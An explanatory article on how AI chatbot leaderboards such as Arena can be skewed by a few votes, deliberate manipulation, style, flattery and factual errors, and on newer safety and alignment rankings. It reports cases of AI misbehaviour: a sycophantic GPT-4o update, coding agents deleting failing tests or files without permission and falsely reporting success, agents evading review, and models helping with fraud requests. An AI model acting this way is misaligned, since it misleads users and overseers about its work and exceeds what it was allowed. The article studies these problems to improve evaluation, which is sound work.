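A ranking built on tens of thousands of votes can depend on a handful of them. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) introduces a program that estimates how much each vote affects the gap between two models, removes the most influential votes and recalculates the scores. The researchers ran it on old public data from Arena, on related leaderboards and, for comparison, on basketball results. The table shows how few results they had to remove to change first place.

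| Data | Total results | Removed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench, human judges | 3,355 | 92 | 2.74% |

In the two Chatbot Arena votes, a version of GPT-4 that ranked second lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Removing those votes moved it ahead of another version of GPT-4. The Bradley-Terry model gives such upsets a lot of influence. If a model leads its opponent by 300 points, the formula predicts it will win 85% of the time, so a loss lowers its score nearly six times as much as a win raises it.

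MT-Bench was much more robust. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because its 80 questions were carefully written and its judges were experts. They recommend that arenas ask voters how confident they are, filter out uninformative prompts and send specialized questions to people who can judge them.

These results describe the worst case. An accident would not remove exactly the two most influential votes, and the two GPT-4 versions were so close that their order hardly mattered. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) tested both points on the same kind of old public data in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*. With their method, removing five votes or reversing three changed the top model. Moving the lower model's whole confidence interval above the other's took on average 13 times as many changes across their datasets. Thirty random changes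 barely affected the overall order. Treating models with overlapping intervals as tied therefore protects readers fairly well from accidents, but less well from someone who chooses votes deliberately.

Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, measured what deliberate manipulation could achieve. They thank Angelopoulos for his "generous and thoughtful insights". Using about 100,000 old public votes on 55 models, they simulated dishonest voting, prompts chosen to suit one model, and the entry of extra copies of other models:

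- Dishonest votes, up to 10,000 of them, raised a model by as many as 20 places. A rise of two or three places often took fewer than 2,000.
- Well-chosen prompts raised a model by up to 15 places, even though every vote could be sincere.
- Extra copies of other models also raised a model by up to 15 places, though usually by one to seven.
- Copies and prompts together raised one model by 45 places.

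For ethical reasons, Fleisig and colleagues didn't try any of this on the live site. Their main results on dishonest voting also assume that the voter can tell which models wrote the answers, which the researchers could do often but not always. The number of votes needed to distort a ranking grows roughly in proportion to its total votes. Arena's main text ranking has more than 5 million votes, so 2% is about 100,000. Its smaller rankings, such as those for code and search, have about as many votes as the simulated one and are easier to move.

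Angelopoulos co-wrote a 2025 paper on the manipulation of voting leaderboards. According to Huang and colleagues, he and his co-authors found that an attacker could accurately identify which model wrote an answer. They recommended that sites make voters log in, limit how fast they can vote and look for suspicious patterns. By the end of 2025, about half of Arena's users were logged in, according to Latent Space's notes.

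Requiring voters to log in makes false votes harder to cast, but it doesn't address sincere votes on carefully chosen prompts. Fleisig and colleagues suggest grouping similar prompts and giving each group the same weight, so that submitting many prompts of one kind has less effect. To counter extra copies, they tried giving less weight to wins by low-ranked models. This cut the largest possible rise from 15 places to 8 but slightly increased the average rise, from 2.74 places to 2.81.

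Fresh votes are a partial defense here too. They dilute a single burst of false votes, just as they dilute a lucky start, but they can't dilute a campaign that keeps adding false votes as fast as honest ones arrive.

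## What votes say about style, flattery, accuracy and safety

Even if no developer or voter cheats, votes may reward the wrong qualities. Angelopoulos agrees that voters are biased. "It's not clear whether that's good or bad," he told Latent Space in 2024, adding that he and his colleagues tried to describe people's preferences without judging them. To account for voters favoring long answers, he prefers to let people vote as they like and then estimate from the votes how much length influenced them, rather than limit the length of answers or tell people to ignore length.

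### Style control

People tend to prefer longer answers, and many like headings, lists and bold type. Some readers of the leaderboard want to know which model would win if the answers looked alike. Style control tries to tell them by adding a term to the Bradley-Terry model. With one style feature, the formula is

log-odds that A wins = (b_A − b_B) + g × (style difference)

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of A's chance of winning to its chance of losing. The strengths b_A and b_B are Arena scores rescaled so that one unit equals about 174 points. The style difference is, for example, how much longer A's answer is than B's, and g is how strongly voters respond to it. The regression estimates the strengths and g together from the votes.

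Suppose b_A − b_B is 0.2 and A's longer answers add 0.25 to its log-odds of winning. The log-odds are then 0.45, and A wins about 61% of the votes. If both models' answers had the same style, the log-odds would be 0.2 and A would win about 55%. On Arena's usual scale, A's lead would fall from 78 points to 35.

The regression can separate the two effects because model A's answer is longer than model B's in some battles and shorter in others. If A wins more often when its answer is longer, the regression attributes the difference to length.

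Arena adjusts its rankings for an answer's length, headings, lists and bold type. When it introduced style control in August 2024, length had by far the largest effect. GPT-4o mini, whose second-place rank had made people suspicious, fell in the adjusted ranking, as did xAI's Grok 2 mini. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the largest Llama 3.1 model rose.

Style control was optional at first. Angelopoulos told Latent Space that by making it the default "you're introducing your opinion", and suggested a poll of the community. One of the hosts replied that "no opinion is an opinion". The host had a point, since an unadjusted ranking also reflects a choice to count the appeal of formatting as part of a model's quality. Arena made style control the default in May 2025.

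Angelopoulos said that the regression method removes the effect of style "under certain conditions, not always verifiable ones". One condition, which often fails, is that longer answers don't also tend to be better in ways the regression leaves out. For example, an answer to a tax question may be longer because it mentions an exception that applies to the user. If the user votes for it because of the exception, the regression still attributes some of the win to length, so a model that often includes such details gets a lower score than it deserves.

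Style control also corrects only for the features that Arena measures. If voters like a confident tone, a model that always sounds confident will still benefit, unless its confidence correlates with length or formatting.

### Flattery

In April 2025 Arena extended the method to tone. An AI model labeled the sentiment of each answer, from very negative to very positive, and Arena found that positive answers tended to win more votes. This is weak evidence about sycophancy, because an answer's tone doesn't show whether it corrects a user's false claim or agrees with it.

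The best-known case of user approval leading to flattery involved ChatGPT. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that praised users excessively and endorsed bad ideas. The company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI said it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the reward that had been holding sycophancy in check. The update had done well in trials with users, although some expert testers felt something was slightly off.

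Those ratings differ from Arena votes because a ChatGPT user rates one answer alone, while an Arena voter sees two and may notice that one is flattering. Voters who notice the flattery may still like it.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), by Myra Cheng and colleagues, reports two experiments with 1,604 participants, who read or received advice about conflicts with others, some of it from a sycophantic model. The sycophantic advice made them more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated it higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

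The experiments are good evidence that people reward flattery about their own conduct. They don't show how much flattery helps a model on Arena, where there is less to flatter in many conversations. For example, Chiang estimated in 2024 that 20% to 30% of questions were about coding.

An Arena visitor who votes after one or two answers will also miss cases where a model gives in only after a longer argument. Ruihong Huang (2026), in *Measuring LLM Sycophancy under Sustained Multi-Turn Pressure*, had an AI model play a mistaken user who kept arguing for up to 25 turns. The test covered seven models and 200 items, half of them questions with a false assumption and half unethical requests. Every model gave in more often as the conversation got longer. Where the models' written reasoning was available, it often still contained the correct position even when the answer gave in. No people took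 part, so the experiment didn't measure what voters like.

### Whether voters notice errors

To check the quality of votes, Chiang and colleagues' 2024 paper had experts judge a sample of battles between GPT-4 Turbo and two weaker models, using a search engine to check facts. Voters agreed with individual experts in 72% to 83% of cases, and the experts agreed with each other in 79% to 90%, so voters did only somewhat worse than a second expert would have. These comparisons were fairly easy because GPT-4 Turbo was clearly stronger than its opponents, while the models at the top of the ranking today are much closer in strength.

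Surge AI, which supplies developers with data labeled by people, got a far worse result when it reviewed 500 Arena votes. It disagreed with 52% of them and strongly disagreed with 39%. Surge has a commercial interest in this conclusion, since it sells more careful human judgments. According to The Next Web, Angelopoulos named it among the companies that Arena competes with "for the same dollar". Some of the disagreements must have been matters of taste, but if only the strong ones were voters' mistakes, nearly two in five votes would still be wrong.

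Such mistakes matter more when they favor one model. Suppose careful voters prefer model A to model B 70% of the time. If half of all voters are careless and choose at random, A still leads with 60% of the votes. If the careless half instead choose B's more impressive-looking answers 80% of the time, A gets only 45% and B is wrongly ranked first. Collecting more votes would not correct either result.

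Angelopoulos conceded in 2024 that some users are better judges than others and that this is hard to measure in ordinary battles. He also said that Arena's voters were "obviously not reflective of the general population", but thought that might be acceptable because they were power users who really cared about AI. Such users may be good judges of a chatbot's usefulness, but their enthusiasm doesn't mean they check its facts.

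### Checking facts separately

By June 2026 Angelopoulos was saying that Arena measured objective criteria as well as preferences. The following month, Arena acknowledged that votes may not always reflect factual accuracy, because checking facts by hand is slow. It introduced an optional ranking that combines votes with automated fact-checking:

1. Arena picks battles at random and splits each answer into single claims. It keeps only those that someone could verify on the web. The age of the US president qualifies, but whether the president is doing a good job doesn't.
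2. AI search agents estimate the probability that each claim is true. Arena corrects these estimates using a separate set of claims whose accuracy has already been established.
3. The answer with the higher average probability wins the comparison, and a larger gap counts as a stronger win.
4. Arena fits one set of scores to the votes and the factual comparisons together, giving the factual part a weight of 25% by default.

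If only one answer makes checkable claims, it ties when those claims are true overall and loses when they are false. A model therefore can't lose on accuracy by declining to answer. Arena relies on the votes to penalize a model that declines for being unhelpful.

Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* defines the standard of truth as what credible sources on the internet support. That standard works better for a date or a programming function than for a question on which good sources disagree.

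Arena checked more than 2 million claims from about 170,000 battles. In ordinary text battles, answers averaged five claims, 87% of which were true. If each claim had an independent 13% chance of being false, about half of five-claim answers would contain at least one error. Errors probably cluster in certain answers, which would make the share lower, but voters must often be choosing between answers with mistakes.

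Arena found only a weak positive correlation between models' preference scores and their factuality scores. Most of the models that voters liked best lost points as accuracy counted for more. OpenAI's GPT models and the Grok models rose or stayed level, while Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models fell or stayed level. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 fell sharply. Nearly every developer's preference scores had risen over time, but only OpenAI's flagship models had also become steadily more accurate.

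These results show that a high Arena score is a poor guide to accuracy, but voters aren't necessarily overlooking errors. A voter may notice a wrong date and still choose the answer because it explains the subject better. Refusals also weaken the correlation, because a model that declines to answer makes no false claims but loses votes. Arena has the data for a more direct test, which would take battles where only one answer was accurate and count how often that answer won.

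It also claimed, too strongly, that at the default weight, models that aren't factual will be "essentially unable to top the leaderboard". With just two models, the combined win rate is 75% of the leader's share of the votes plus 25% of its share of the factual comparisons. A model with 60% of the votes would stay ahead as long as it won more than 20% of the factual comparisons. A model with 51.4% of the votes, which is a 10-point rating lead, would fall behind if it won less than about 46%. The adjustment can easily reorder models that are nearly tied, but a clear favorite can keep its place even if it is fairly inaccurate.

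There is some evidence that voters reward software that works. In November 2026 Arena described a method in which AI agents judge an application by using it. Training a model only on what these agents found raised its Arena score by 50 points. People can see when a button does nothing, but they can't see in the same way that a statement about tax law is false.

### Why a preference score is not a safety score

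A visitor may prefer an answer because it is unsafe. If someone asks for a convincing phishing email, a model that writes one will probably beat a model that refuses. A safety test would score the refusal higher. The index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), for example, measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. It includes a test of whether models still refuse when users try common tricks.

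In 2024 Angelopoulos proposed measuring safety through a game in which people try to make an AI model break its rules. Each game has a clear winner, so the Bradley-Terry model can score the people as well as the AI models. An AI model then earns more credit for resisting a skilled attacker than for resisting a beginner. Unlike ordinary votes, these scores account for differences in people's skill, but they measure only resistance to deliberate attacks.

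Agents raise another problem, because users may not see what an agent did. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes an agent that had to update a set of software tests. It deleted one it had failed to convert, then said that the tests had been converted. A user who believed this would have been satisfied. Arena's agent ranking relies on users' responses, so it can reward an agent for a false report unless something else shows that the report is false.

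Zhang and colleagues at Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, examined 8,600 real coding sessions. They found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of sessions and seriously evaded monitoring or review in about 2%. A session could count toward both figures. The researchers couldn't reliably rank the models because each had worked on a different, non-random set of tasks.

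### The Alignment Index

Arena says its October 2026 Alignment Index measures how well models "act in line with human intent". It compares 27 models across 90,000 real agent sessions. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the highest scorers, and newer generations did better than older ones. But Arena reported that even the leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks that they had never run.

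The index directly addresses the weakness of votes, since a satisfied user may never discover either of those examples. But it needs a lot of data, because serious misconduct is rare. If Arena had divided the sessions evenly, each model would have had about 3,300. With misconduct in 2% of them, the 95% interval would run from about 1.5% to 2.5%. That would distinguish a model with a 2% rate from one with 4%, but not from one with 2.3%. The models would also need comparable tasks. Otherwise, those that people trusted with harder or longer jobs could look worse than they were.

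Developers themselves use real sessions as one of several kinds of evidence. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which people deliberately try to provoke bad behavior. It treats each as having its own blind spots. Arena's index is closest to the monitoring and has the advantage of covering competing developers' models.

Following the user's intent is also only part of safety, because an agent that helps a criminal steal someone's savings is doing what its user intends.

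Arena previewed a safety ranking for AI agents on December 3, 2026. According to 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report, Arena picked 735 dangerous requests from 180,000 real conversations, including requests involving cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy. It gave every request five times to each of 15 open-weight models in a sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access. Other AI models judged whether the tested model had helped.

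On average, the models complied in about 15% of runs. The rate was 3.6% for Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, 8.4% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 44.2% for MiniMax's M3.1 Flash. Models complied more often with requests for fraud (18.9%) than for cyberattacks (11.6%). When a model started by using a tool, it complied in 26.9% of runs, compared with 2.1% when it started with a written reply.

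Over five attempts at the same request, the average compliance rate rose to 28.8%, and M3.1 Flash's rose to 68.3%. The extra chances to comply are a simpler explanation for the rise than 凤凰网's view that repeated asking weakens a model's resistance, since no live user pressed the model after a refusal. If M3.1 Flash had an independent 44.2% chance of complying each time, it would have complied at least once with about 95% of the requests. The actual figure was much lower, so it must have refused some requests consistently and accepted others often.

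AI models, not human voters, scored the results in this ranking. Arena chose the requests in advance and gave the same ones to every model, so it is a fixed test, although the requests come from real use. It can therefore become contaminated like any other fixed test. Arena has already given prompts to developers, and some of the 735 requests may be among them. The preview also left out closed models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, which Arena plans to test next.
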